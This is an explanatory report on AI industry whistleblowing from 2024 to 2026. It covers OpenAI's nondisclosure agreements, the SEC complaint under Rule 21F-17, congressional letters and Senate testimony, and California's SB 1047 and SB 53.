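Trust at OpenAI may already have been poor. That spring, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the superalignment team, citing a leak. In a podcast interview that Mowshowitz summarises, Aschenbrenner said he had earlier sent the board a memo about weak security after a major incident, and that the personnel department gave him an official warning for it. He said the company told him that without the memo he would have received only a warning instead of being fired. Mowshowitz had seen no response from OpenAI more than a week later. If Aschenbrenner's account is accurate, even a confidential report to the board could get an employee fired, which is a strong argument for anonymity.

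### Company policies since the letter

OpenAI said the same day that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial". It also pointed to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by board members and company safety leaders, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The hotline dated from April, before the controversy. The statement did not accept or reject the four principles. Google declined to comment. Juliette Powell, who studies employee protests at New York University, told TechRepublic that large technology companies were unlikely to agree to such demands and enforce them.

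In October 2024 OpenAI became the first leading AI company to publish its internal whistleblowing policy. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it as vague and noted that reports went through the legal team that would have to defend the company. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page document with a much more detailed *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026). Employees can now report an "AI safety concern" without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The compliance team reviews the report and may send it to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. Staff may also go to regulators or Congress without telling OpenAI first.

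In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of its thirteen recommendations. But it was unclear whether employees could enforce the promise of no retaliation in court, and the policy gave them no way to appeal the outcome of a review.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower whistleblowing policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) credits Anthropic with being the first to publish such a policy without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* also limits what the company may put in its contracts.

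| Request in the letter | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| No nondisparagement over risks | Dropped the clause from standard exit papers in 2024; did not release people with mutual agreements | Any such clause must allow people to raise safety concerns and to reveal that the clause exists |
| Anonymous process reaching the board, regulators and an independent body | Anonymous line to the compliance team, which may involve the board; staff must contact authorities themselves | Anonymous reports of breaches of the scaling policy; quarterly updates to the board |
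| Open criticism, in public if necessary | Encourages debate inside the company; treats unauthorised media leaks as misconduct | Will not use nondisparagement terms to discourage public safety concerns |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information as a last resort | No general promise | No such promise among its governance commitments |

An appendix to OpenAI's policy makes an exception to its position on going public for staff in the European Union. EU law may protect an employee who goes to the press about a suspected breach of EU law if she first reported it and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. This protection is close to the letter's last request. An engineer in Dublin may therefore have a protection that the policy does not offer one in San Francisco.

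Other companies have disclosed less. In the Future of Life Institute's survey of AI companies, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), Elon Musk's xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, and the Chinese developer Z.ai preferred not to answer. In January 2026, AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as not having published their policies. A month earlier, Max Tegmark, whose institute ran the survey, had praised Google for becoming more open about its policy, according to Fortune. One AI company, which AIWI has not named, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish their policies.

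### From a pledge to a law

From the start, the organisers wanted general government oversight of AI as well as company promises. Kokotajlo told the New York Times that AI development needed a "democratically accountable, transparent governance structure", and the group called on lawmakers to regulate the industry. Lessig came closer to asking for a whistleblower law later that month, when he told Gazetteer SF that he was considering "legislation, or litigation" to secure his clients' freedom to speak.

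In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan told Altman that employees had announced in the letter that they had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly". The quotation came from Kokotajlo's resignation message to his team, not from the letter. The letter addresses the whole industry and mentions OpenAI only in its list of signatories.

Unlike a law, OpenAI's pledge bound only OpenAI. As Bullock and Arnold point out, other AI companies could still offer their staff equally broad contracts. Wilson and colleagues later cited the letter when they proposed terms for a statute. Under their proposal, companies could not stop employees from telling the government about significant risks to public welfare, illegal acts or broken public commitments. The last category would cover the rushed tests in Hilton's example.

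California acted on a similar idea before Congress did. Governor Gavin Newsom convened a group of experts whose report referred to the letter, AIWI notes. The report's recommendations fed into SB 53, an AI transparency law with whistleblower protections that Newsom signed in September 2025. According to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*, OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against bills with whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, although Anthropic publicly supported SB 53.

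Wilson and colleagues' proposal covered only what employees may tell the government, but the letter's signatories had also wanted a right to warn the public. Grassley's bill covers reports to officials and within the company, but not to the press. Confidential reports to an agency are easier to reconcile with protecting trade secrets, but they help only if the agency understands the warning and acts on it.

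## The SEC complaint and the letters from Congress, July and August 2024

By the end of June 2024, one or more current or former OpenAI employees had filed a complaint with the SEC about the company's contracts. They filed anonymously through the law firm of whistleblower attorney Stephen Kohn. In *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn*, Kohn (2024) explained that they wanted an investigation of both the agreements and any misconduct that the agreements might have scared employees out of reporting. On 1 July, he sent a seven-page letter to Gary Gensler, then the SEC's chair, asking for immediate action. The complaint is still confidential, but newspapers reported on the letter within two weeks.

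The SEC was a natural place to complain about the contracts, even though it has no particular expertise in AI. One of its rules prohibits agreements that discourage people from reporting to it, and it had been penalising companies for such agreements since 2015.

### Rule 21F-17

The SEC adopted Rule 21F-17 in 2011 to protect the whistleblower programme that Congress had created in the Dodd-Frank Act. The rule's main provision, in the eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, prohibits "any action to impede an individual" from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. The ban includes "enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement", with an exception for certain information that lawyers hold about their clients. If an employee has approached the SEC, a second provision lets its staff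 talk to her without first asking her company's lawyers.

Because the ban covers "any action", the SEC treats a contract's wording as a possible violation even if the company never sues or threatens anyone. Three settlements show how the SEC has applied the rule.

| Company | Year | What the contract required | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBR, an engineering contractor | 2015 | Employees needed permission from the company's lawyers before discussing certain matters with outsiders | $130,000 |
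| Monolith Resources, a private energy and technology company | 2023 | Departing employees gave up whistleblower awards | $225,000 |
| A unit of the bank JPMorgan Chase | 2024 | Clients had to keep their agreements with the firm confidential | $18 million |

According to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Rule 21F-17 Violations*, the firm represented the whistleblower in the KBR case, the first of its kind. KBR had written its confidentiality statement before the Dodd-Frank Act. It agreed to correct the wording and to contact employees who had signed, but the SEC penalised it anyway. OpenAI could therefore face a penalty for its old contracts even though it dropped the nondisparagement clause in May 2024.

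The Monolith case is the closest to OpenAI's. Monolith's agreements with departing employees allowed them to file a charge with any government agency but required them to give up any money they might receive as a result. Twenty-two people signed. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) pointed out that the SEC found no evidence that the term had discouraged any of them from reporting a violation. The SEC still imposed the penalty because the term removed an incentive to report. In setting the amount, the SEC (2023) considered that Monolith had since told former employees they could accept awards.

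Monolith was also the first privately held company the SEC had charged over such agreements, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Sanctions Privately Held Company for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule*. OpenAI was private too, which is why the Sarbanes-Oxley Act did so little for its staff. But Rule 21F-17 applies to any "person", a word that in law normally includes companies, public or private. Private companies can also break securities law, for example by misleading the investors who buy their equity. When the SEC announced the Monolith settlement, its regional director Jason Burt warned that the rule bound "both private and public companies".

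Some lawyers doubt that the SEC has the power to go this far. The attorney Keith Paul Bishop raised the question in *SEC Settles More Rule 21F-17(a) Cases, But Has It Exceeded Its Authority?* after seven more companies settled. Companies usually settle these cases, as Monolith did without admitting or denying the findings, and a settlement doesn't establish that a court would agree with the SEC. OpenAI could have afforded to contest the SEC's authority in court.

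### The four allegations

Kohn's letter to Gensler listed four ways OpenAI's contracts had broken the rule. He had sent the SEC the agreements as exhibits, but outsiders have not seen them. The exit papers Vox published in May allow only a partial check of his claims, because the whistleblowers also complained about other contracts, including those people signed to join OpenAI.

Kohn's first allegation was that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Such an exception matters because a report that a company deceived its investors is likely to harm the company's reputation. Kohn cited a 2022 case in which the SEC penalised the security company Brink's. But the exit agreement that Vox published let former employees give information to any federal agency, so the allegation doesn't fit that agreement well. OpenAI had been using the nondisparagement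 provision since 2019, and earlier versions, or the company's employment contracts, may have lacked the exception.

The second allegation was that employees needed OpenAI's consent before they could disclose confidential information to federal authorities, which would be a serious violation and very similar to KBR's. An employee who believed that OpenAI had lied to investors about its safety tests would have to ask the company's lawyers for permission to report it, and they could refuse or warn the managers she meant to report. Nicodemus, the editor of the trade publication Compliance Week, described a slightly different term, which required employees to notify the company about their contacts with regulators. The SEC had objected to that kind of term too, and in 2023 the games company Activision Blizzard settled with it over a requirement that departing employees report any contact from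 a regulator. The exit papers from Vox contain the opposite of a consent requirement, so the evidence for this allegation must be in the contracts that remain confidential.

Kohn also objected to the secrecy of the agreements. He argued that if a contract violates securities law, a promise to keep it secret is a promise to hide a violation. He cited the JPMorgan case as precedent, in which clients had promised not to reveal the existence or terms of their agreements. OpenAI's exit papers also required employees to keep the terms secret "now and forever", but OpenAI could answer that the papers' general exception for government agencies would have allowed an employee to show the contract to the SEC. The rule protects only communication with SEC staff, so it would not have helped an employee who wanted to warn a colleague about the contract or show it to a journalist.

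Kohn's last allegation, that employees had to waive whistleblower awards, is the strongest. The SEC normally pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects, provided their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. If a former OpenAI employee's report had led to a $20 million penalty, she would have been entitled to between $2 million and $6 million, which could compensate her for never working at a leading AI company again. The published exit papers contain the waiver alongside permission to contact agencies, just as Monolith's did. The SEC had penalised at least six other companies over such waivers, going back to 2016. OpenAI had little defence on this point unless it could persuade a court that the rule didn't apply to it.

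Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four remedies the whistleblowers requested. They asked the SEC to make OpenAI hand over every contract that contained a nondisclosure agreement, tell all past and current employees about the violations and their right to report to the SEC, and correct its "culture of secrecy". They also asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for every improper agreement. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* reports that they wanted the SEC to inspect agreements with investors as well. The request to notify employees of the violations went further than OpenAI's notice of 23 May, which released people from a clause without conceding that the company had broken any law.

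### What the SEC could and could not fix

Even if the SEC complaint had fully succeeded, Rule 21F-17 would have helped the engineer with the cyberattack model only if she suspected that her company had misled investors. The rule would not have stopped the company from firing her for reporting to another agency.

Kohn tried to connect the case to AI safety through Executive Order 14110, which President Joe Biden had issued in October 2023. The order described AI's risks and directed federal agencies to enforce existing laws against fraud and other harms from the technology. Kohn argued that it obliged the SEC to enforce its whistleblower rule in the AI industry. Citing the order gave Gensler a political reason to prioritize the case but added little to the legal argument. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

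Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* (2024) reports that his firm also argued the contracts might violate other laws, including the Defend Trade Secrets Act. That act protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official to report a suspected violation of law. Congress had therefore already accepted that a company's secrets could go to the government in some circumstances, but here too the employee must suspect that a law has been broken. Kohn recommended that AI employees with safety concerns file anonymous complaints with the SEC or the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates futures markets. This makes sense as a way to hide their identity, but neither agency is responsible for deciding whether an AI model is safe to release.

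### OpenAI's reply and the SEC's silence

OpenAI's spokesperson Hannah Wong told the Washington Post that the company had "made important changes to our departure process to remove nondisparagement terms". Her statement addressed the clause that had caused the scandal in May, but not the alleged terms on prior consent and awards, which would have been violations even in a contract without a nondisparagement clause.

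It was also unclear which contracts were still in force. Kohn sometimes called them "prior NDAs" and asked the SEC to review the changes OpenAI was apparently making. Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs* (2024) could not establish whether the company still used them. OpenAI sent employees another notice in July and updated its documents again. By October, its published whistleblowing policy stated that it did not prohibit anyone from giving documents to the SEC or filing a complaint there. OpenAI's announcement of its revised policy (2026) again lists the SEC among the agencies staff may report to. The policy should leave current employees in little doubt that they may contact the SEC, but it does not settle whether the older contracts were legal.

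The SEC told reporters that it "does not comment on the existence or nonexistence" of whistleblower submissions. By early December 2026 it had apparently taken no public action against OpenAI over the agreements. The agency often investigates in private and closes cases without an announcement, so it may have looked into the complaint and found the evidence weak or accepted OpenAI's corrections as sufficient. It may also have had other priorities.

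The SEC's priorities changed after Trump took office in January 2025 and Paul Atkins replaced Gensler as chair. As late as October 2025, the new leadership had brought no case under Rule 21F-17. Then in May 2026 the SEC settled with the retailer Foot Locker, whose separation agreements had made departing employees waive whistleblower awards, a term similar to the one in OpenAI's exit papers. Regulatory Oversight, a legal news site, took the settlement as a sign that the SEC would continue to enforce the rule. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty, so it could still bring a case over agreements signed in early 2024.

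OpenAI's planned stock market listing might reveal more about the SEC complaint. The company submitted its plans to the SEC in June 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*. Companies that sell shares to the public must disclose important legal proceedings, including any they know the government is considering. For now, there is no public ruling on the 2024 complaint that other AI employees could cite when their own contracts contain similar terms.

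### Two Washington Post reports and a Senate office

The letter became public on 13 July 2024, when the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers alleged OpenAI had illegally barred staff from airing safety risks. The day before, the newspaper had published a separate investigation of how OpenAI tested GPT-4o, the model behind the talking version of ChatGPT that the company presented in May.

OpenAI had introduced a new procedure for checking whether a model posed a catastrophic risk, which it defined as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. Three people familiar with the matter told the Post that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a launch date that the company's leaders had already chosen. The tests took just one week. "We basically failed at the process," one of the three people said. The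 Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* reports that the company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. Windows Central reports that an OpenAI spokesperson admitted the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

This was very close to Hilton's example of rushed safety tests. The law gave these employees little protection, and they spoke to a newspaper anonymously. OpenAI's 2023 promise to the White House to test its models was voluntary. Even the "substantial and specific danger" standard might not have helped, because the employees were objecting to a hurried process. They would probably have needed evidence of a particular danger in GPT-4o, which a hurried test is less likely to produce.

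The whistleblowers gave Grassley's office a copy of the SEC letter, and on Monday 15 July his staff passed it to several news organisations, including the Associated Press, Reuters and Law360. The Associated Press article *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that his office described the people who provided it as "legally protected whistleblowers". Kohn's firm says the Post obtained its own copy from an unnamed "Congressional source", who may or may not have worked for Grassley.

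In a statement to reporters, Grassley said that the company's practices appeared to discourage whistleblowers from speaking up and from receiving the awards they were due. "OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements must change," he added. He was publicly involved ten months before he introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and OpenAI insiders had approached him. Any who had signed the exit agreement took a somewhat greater risk in going to him than in going to the SEC, because the agreement's exceptions did not mention Congress.

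### Five senators write to OpenAI

Brian Schatz, a Democrat from Hawaii, sent Altman the first congressional letter on 22 July, joined by the Democrats Ben Ray Luján, Peter Welch and Mark Warner and the independent Angus King. They argued that OpenAI's safety was a public concern partly because the company was working with national security and defence agencies. Schatz, Luján and colleagues (2024) asked twelve questions and requested answers by 13 August.

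Only four of the questions dealt with employees' ability to raise concerns. The others covered subjects such as model theft, outside testing before release and monitoring misuse afterwards. The senators asked whether OpenAI would let government agencies test its next major model before release, and whether it would keep its promise to devote 20 percent of its computing resources to safety research.

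They asked OpenAI to confirm that it would not enforce permanent nondisparagement agreements. They also asked about tender offers, a problem that its notice in May had left open. They wanted to know whether the company would remove any other provisions that it could use to penalise people who criticised it in public, "such as the ability to prevent employees from selling their equity", and, if not, what would stop it from using them to discourage whistleblowers. They noted that OpenAI required its suppliers to ban retaliation and give whistleblowers a way to report concerns, and asked whether OpenAI followed the same rules itself.

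Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July, almost two weeks before the deadline. NDTV reports that he promised OpenAI would not enforce nondisparagement agreements against current or former employees, except where the agreement was mutual. OpenAI had made the same exception in May. Kwon also described the anonymous hotline and an employee handbook that banned retaliation and told staff they could report to any government agency.

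Kwon's answer about tender offers was much weaker. The senators had asked about OpenAI's power to keep people from selling their equity, and he only repeated the assurance from May that the company would not cancel that equity. Critics with unsold units still had no promise that they could sell on the same terms as everyone else.

In July 2023 OpenAI had promised to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", over four years, to the problem of controlling AI much more intelligent than people. Kwon wrote that the company was keeping this commitment, which he said applied to safety work across OpenAI over several years. The original promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, which would shrink as a share of the total as the company acquired more chips. A reader could easily take Kwon's answer to mean a fifth of all its computing power. Outsiders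 had no way to check whether OpenAI was meeting even the original promise.

Altman said on social media that OpenAI was working on an agreement to give the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body that evaluated AI models, early access to its next major model. This was a partial yes to the senators' question about government testing.

Kohn told the Post that the senators' requests were also "not sufficient" to undo the effect of the contracts on OpenAI's culture, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* (2024). He wanted to know what the company would do to become an organisation "that welcomes oversight". His worry is reasonable, because employees who have spent years under a threat may not believe a notice that withdraws it. A company's culture is also much harder for a senator to check than the text of a contract.

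### Grassley's three questions

Grassley's staff had meanwhile been asking OpenAI for records, and spoke to the company on 19 and 29 July. On 1 August, the day after Kwon replied to the other senators, Grassley wrote to Altman and set a deadline of 15 August. He signed as the ranking member of the Budget Committee, its most senior Republican. Democrats controlled the Senate, so he could not force OpenAI to answer.

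Grassley (2024) cited the SEC letter, the right to warn letter and both of the Post's reports. He repeated employees' statements that OpenAI had "squeezed" and "skirted" its safety procedures for GPT-4o. These references are good evidence that he was paying attention to the events of that summer, although he also wrote that he had been warning about restrictive nondisclosure agreements for more than a decade.

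He asked three questions, all much narrower than those of the Schatz group:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, nondisparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many requests had it received from employees since the start of 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities? He wanted the records of each request, including whether OpenAI had permitted the disclosure.
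3. How many SEC investigations had it been subject to in the same period, and what were their grounds and outcomes?

The second question tested the allegation that employees needed OpenAI's consent to contact the government. If OpenAI had ever refused a request, the record would be strong evidence against the company. An answer of "none" would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that no such requirement existed, that nobody had wanted to contact the government, or that employees were afraid to ask. The third question was a way around the SEC's refusal to comment, since OpenAI would probably know if the agency had begun a formal investigation.

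It is unclear what OpenAI told him. Kwon's reply to the other senators answered part of the first question by describing the changes to the contracts. The new agreements themselves would be more useful, because a lawyer could check whether they still contained, for instance, the waiver of awards.

Like the bill he later introduced, Grassley's letter dealt mainly with "protected disclosures to government regulators" and not with warnings to the public.

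### Warren and Trahan

Elizabeth Warren and Lori Trahan, both Democrats from Massachusetts, wrote a week later, on 8 August. They had read Kwon's reply, and most of their questions were meant to find out whether the policies in it worked. They set a deadline of 22 August.

Warren and Trahan asked how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what had happened in each case, and whether OpenAI had disciplined anyone who used it. With the answers, they could have judged whether employees trusted the hotline enough to use it.

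They also identified a weakness in Kwon's assurance about the employee handbook. It was unclear which document would govern if the handbook allowed staff to report to the government but an employee's contract restricted it. A company can usually rewrite its handbook when it likes, but a signed contract stays in force until both sides change it or the company gives up its rights. They requested every version of the handbook since January 2022 and copies of the notices OpenAI had sent in May and July. In describing Kwon's reply, however, they wrote that OpenAI had voided the nondisparagement provisions for all current and former employees. They left out the exception for mutual agreements and did not ask how many people the exception covered.

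One of Warren and Trahan's questions was about Microsoft's tests in India, which Kokotajlo had described to the New York Times in June. They pointed out that Microsoft had since withdrawn its denial and admitted that the tests used an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI's safety board had approved it. Kokotajlo had been right about the disputed fact, which helps answer the complaint that the June group offered few specifics and shows how an insider can correct a company's false account. Warren and Trahan also asked for a list of every other case in which OpenAI had bypassed its safety procedures, and asked who had the power to stop a release.

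The rest of the letter was about Altman's finances. When the social media company Reddit announced a partnership with OpenAI, its shares rose 10.5 percent, and Altman's 7.6 percent stake gained $69 million. He had also invested more than $1 million in the chip startup Rain AI, and OpenAI later signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of its chips. Warren and Trahan argued that such deals could give him a reason to release products quickly, and that this made protection for whistleblowers more important. They asked whether OpenAI had ever required him to sell an investment or stay out of a decision. It is unclear whether OpenAI answered these questions.

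Their letter was the only one of the three to raise the possibility of new legislation directly. They said they wanted to know whether Congress needed to protect people who warned of harms from AI, and they listed whistleblower bills they had previously supported, which covered workers who reported misconduct connected with COVID-19 and those who reported to the SEC or the Federal Trade Commission. But Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the following May, and its first cosponsors included Schatz but not Warren.

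## Senate testimony and the months before the bill, September 2024 to May 2025

Members of Congress had asked OpenAI for written answers in the summer of 2024. On 17 September, the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law took sworn testimony from people who had worked in the AI industry, at a hearing titled "Oversight of AI: Insiders' Perspectives". Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, chaired it, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican. It was the subcommittee's sixth hearing on AI in less than two years. Altman had testified at an earlier one, and Hawley remarked that the executives who came before them always seemed to have "a very significant financial interest in what they're saying".

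### What the witnesses had seen

William Saunders, who had spent three years at OpenAI, wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods he or hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. He gave no dates or technical details. His account fits Aschenbrenner's story of a memo to the board about poor security, though the two men may have been describing different problems.

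Like the engineer with the cyberattack model, an employee who found such a weakness might have had no legal violation to report. Grassley's bill later listed security vulnerabilities as a separate category that employees may report.

Helen Toner served on OpenAI's nonprofit board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board removed Altman, who soon returned. She wrote in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024) that the experience taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, she cited Microsoft's tests in India and the hurried launch of GPT-4o, both of which newspapers had already reported. Hawley asked about false information that Altman had allegedly given the board, and she said she would answer as far as her confidentiality obligations allowed. The senators therefore learned little from her about OpenAI that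 was not already public.

Hawley also read out Altman's earlier testimony that OpenAI tested every new system extensively before release, and asked if it was accurate. Toner replied that one could accurately describe the company's work that way, but that the real questions were how much testing was enough and who decided. Her answer shows why laws against fraud protect safety staff so little. An employee who thinks the testing is inadequate has no false statement to report if the company's public statements are vague enough to be true.

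Margaret Mitchell had been a researcher at Microsoft and Google and now worked at the AI company Hugging Face. She said that large companies like to tell senators they have safety and ethics teams, but usually exclude those teams from critical decisions. She said these employees also get fewer promotions, because nobody can prove that a disaster would have happened without them.

David Evan Harris worked on election interference and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023. By the time he testified, neither of his teams still existed. He told the senators that people in the industry compared regulators to a bear that eats only the slowest runner in a group, so each company only has to be a little more responsible than the worst one.

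### What they asked for

Toner listed six "building blocks" for AI policy: whistleblower protection, transparency rules, research funding, independent audits, more technical expertise in government and clearer liability. She wanted employees to have "clear legal channels" for safety concerns that existing whistleblower law does not cover. Saunders asked for "a clear point of contact, and legal protections". *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Whistleblower Network News, 2024) quotes Mitchell's written request for stronger protections and more resources to help workers disclose high-risk systems that companies develop without enough transparency. Harris did not raise the subject at the hearing.

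Late in the session, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to say more about protecting whistleblowers. Saunders began with OpenAI's exit agreement, which he said had made him aware of the legal position of employees who want to talk about problems at their company. He said employees needed to know which part of the government to approach, and to reach an official who understood the problem and could act on it. He also said they needed protection when they suspected a risk to society, even if they did not suspect a crime.

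Mitchell had tried to work out when reporting a concern would breach her NDA. She described the situation as "you and you alone" against a rich company's lawyers, and said an employee might lose the salary needed to pay for a lawyer of their own. She wanted an agency that employees could call with a hypothetical question before they reported anything. She also suggested that companies explain whistleblowing to new staff at orientation.

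These requests go beyond a ban on retaliation. Even if the law had already protected the engineer in San Francisco from dismissal, she would still have had to guess whether to send her test results to the Commerce Department, the Department of Homeland Security or a member of Congress. An official with no AI expertise might then have ignored them.

Toner said the underlying problem was that many worrying practices in the industry were legal. A potential whistleblower had to guess, for example, whether her concern was financial enough for the SEC's rules to cover her. Frances Haugen had used those rules in 2021 by arguing that Facebook had misled its investors. Toner concluded that the need for whistleblower protection "goes hand in hand with the lack of other rules". Legislators could either make the dangerous practices illegal, so that ordinary whistleblower law would cover reports about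 them, or protect reports of danger directly.

### What the senators asked

Blumenthal's open invitation is the only question about whistleblowing in the full record, Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024), and the exchange that followed takes up less than five percent of the text. No senator asked specifically about nondisclosure agreements or retaliation. Blumenthal agreed with Toner that neglecting safety features might be legal and so fall outside "a strict reading of whistleblower laws". He then moved on to whether companies reward employees for safety work.

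The rest of the hearing covered election deepfakes, watermarks for AI-generated content, sexual images of children, privacy, competition with China, and models that anyone can download. Blumenthal and Hawley were also promoting their own framework for AI legislation. When Blumenthal summarised it that afternoon, he listed licensing, an independent oversight body, watermarking, and legal liability, but not whistleblower protection.

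Hawley, the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Tennessee Republican Marsha Blackburn all spoke at the hearing and later became original cosponsors of the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. Klobuchar asked about pay for journalists and deepfakes of candidates. Blackburn asked about Meta's use of personal data and AI systems that act on their own. Hawley's questions about OpenAI's safety procedures came closest to the whistleblowers' concerns. The testimony may have influenced all three senators, but the hearing overlapped with votes and other meetings, and Klobuchar and Blackburn each missed parts of it, so their attendance is weak evidence that it did.

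Neither Grassley, who sat on the full Judiciary Committee, nor Chris Coons, later the bill's leading Democrat, speaks in the transcript. Colleagues mentioned Coons only in connection with legislation on deepfakes. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, an attendee's account, lists the same questioners. It names whistleblower protection first among three recommendations that kept coming up, though its author had worked on the subject before and may have given it more weight than the senators did.

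### California's SB 1047

California's legislature had by then passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that addressed Toner's point in both ways. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and be able to shut down models under their control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz summarized most of the required safeguards as having a safety policy, telling the state what it was and following it.

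If SB 1047 had required OpenAI to follow its published plan, the staff who objected to the rushed tests of GPT-4o might have had a suspected legal violation to report, and California's existing whistleblower statute would then have protected them.

The bill's whistleblower clauses went further by protecting employees who warned the attorney general that a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing critical harm or materially helping someone cause it. The engineer could have reported her test results under these clauses without showing that her company had broken any rule. Her colleague who feared that AI might one day escape human control might also have had a better claim than under the federal standard. "Unreasonable risk" does not obviously require the harm to be close at hand, although a court might have read it to require that.

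On 23 August 2024, two of the OpenAI whistleblowers, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047*, urging Governor Gavin Newsom and the legislature's leaders to make the bill law. They argued that employees would be the first to know if a company was doing something seriously unsafe. Their first piece of evidence against OpenAI was the exit agreement, which they said the company had been able to demand "in the absence of whistleblower protections".

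OpenAI had lobbied against SB 1047 and pointed to federal efforts as an alternative. Saunders and Kokotajlo replied that none of those efforts protected whistleblowers and that Congress had shown no willingness to pass meaningful AI regulation. They added that if Congress ever did, it could override the state law. They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial on balance.

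The two men also praised the bill for protecting only disclosures to government officials, because this kept trade secrets safe. They were therefore willing to support a law that left out the freedom to go public as a last resort, which they had sought in June. Grassley's bill later adopted the same compromise.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September, twelve days after the Senate hearing. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he stressed that the state is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" about smaller ones, and that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting. Neither objection concerned the whistleblower clauses, which the veto also blocked.

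In California, Newsom appointed a working group on advanced AI, and its draft report included a section on protecting whistleblowers. In April 2025, Bullock and Arnold, in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, welcomed that section and called such protections "light-touch" and "innovation-friendly". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, also protected whistleblowers. Bullock and Arnold report favourable reactions to it from some prominent opponents of SB 1047, including Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the policy commentator Dean Ball, so whistleblower protections apparently had support among people who disagreed about regulating AI.

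### Grassley and the campaign for a federal law

On 4 November 2024, Bloomberg Tax's *AI Workers Seek Whistleblower Cover to Expose Emerging Threats* reported that Congress might take up a package of AI measures before the end of the year. In September, Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, had introduced a bill on AI and civil rights that included protection against retaliation. He suggested that any package should give workers ways to identify and address harms from AI. Congress passed no such package, and Markey's bill lapsed in January 2025.

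Grassley led the Senate's whistleblower caucus with Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon. Grassley told Bloomberg Tax that Congress and companies should work "in lock step to strengthen whistleblower protections", and that he saw a growing appetite for filling gaps in the law. His comments show that by November his interest had gone beyond OpenAI's contracts, though he did not announce a bill.

Stephen Kohn, the lawyer behind the SEC complaint, also called for legislation. He said existing law would not cover "the vast majority of issues" that new technology raised, and that courts would be reluctant to act where Congress had not. In June he had been more hopeful about protection from state courts.

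Republicans won control of the Senate, and in January 2025 Grassley became chair of the Judiciary Committee. As chair he could call hearings, direct a larger investigative staff and seek subpoenas. He had less power over the bill itself, which went to the HELP Committee.

The National Whistleblower Center, a non-profit whose board Kohn chairs, says it and other advocates spent the year before the bill calling on Congress to pass one. Its online campaign helped supporters write to their representatives. On 9 May 2025, six days before Grassley introduced the bill, The National Law Review published *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) by Sophie Luskin, a law clerk at Kohn's firm. The article lists seven provisions that an AI whistleblower law should contain. Her case for a law relied on the right to warn letter and the four allegations in the SEC complaint.

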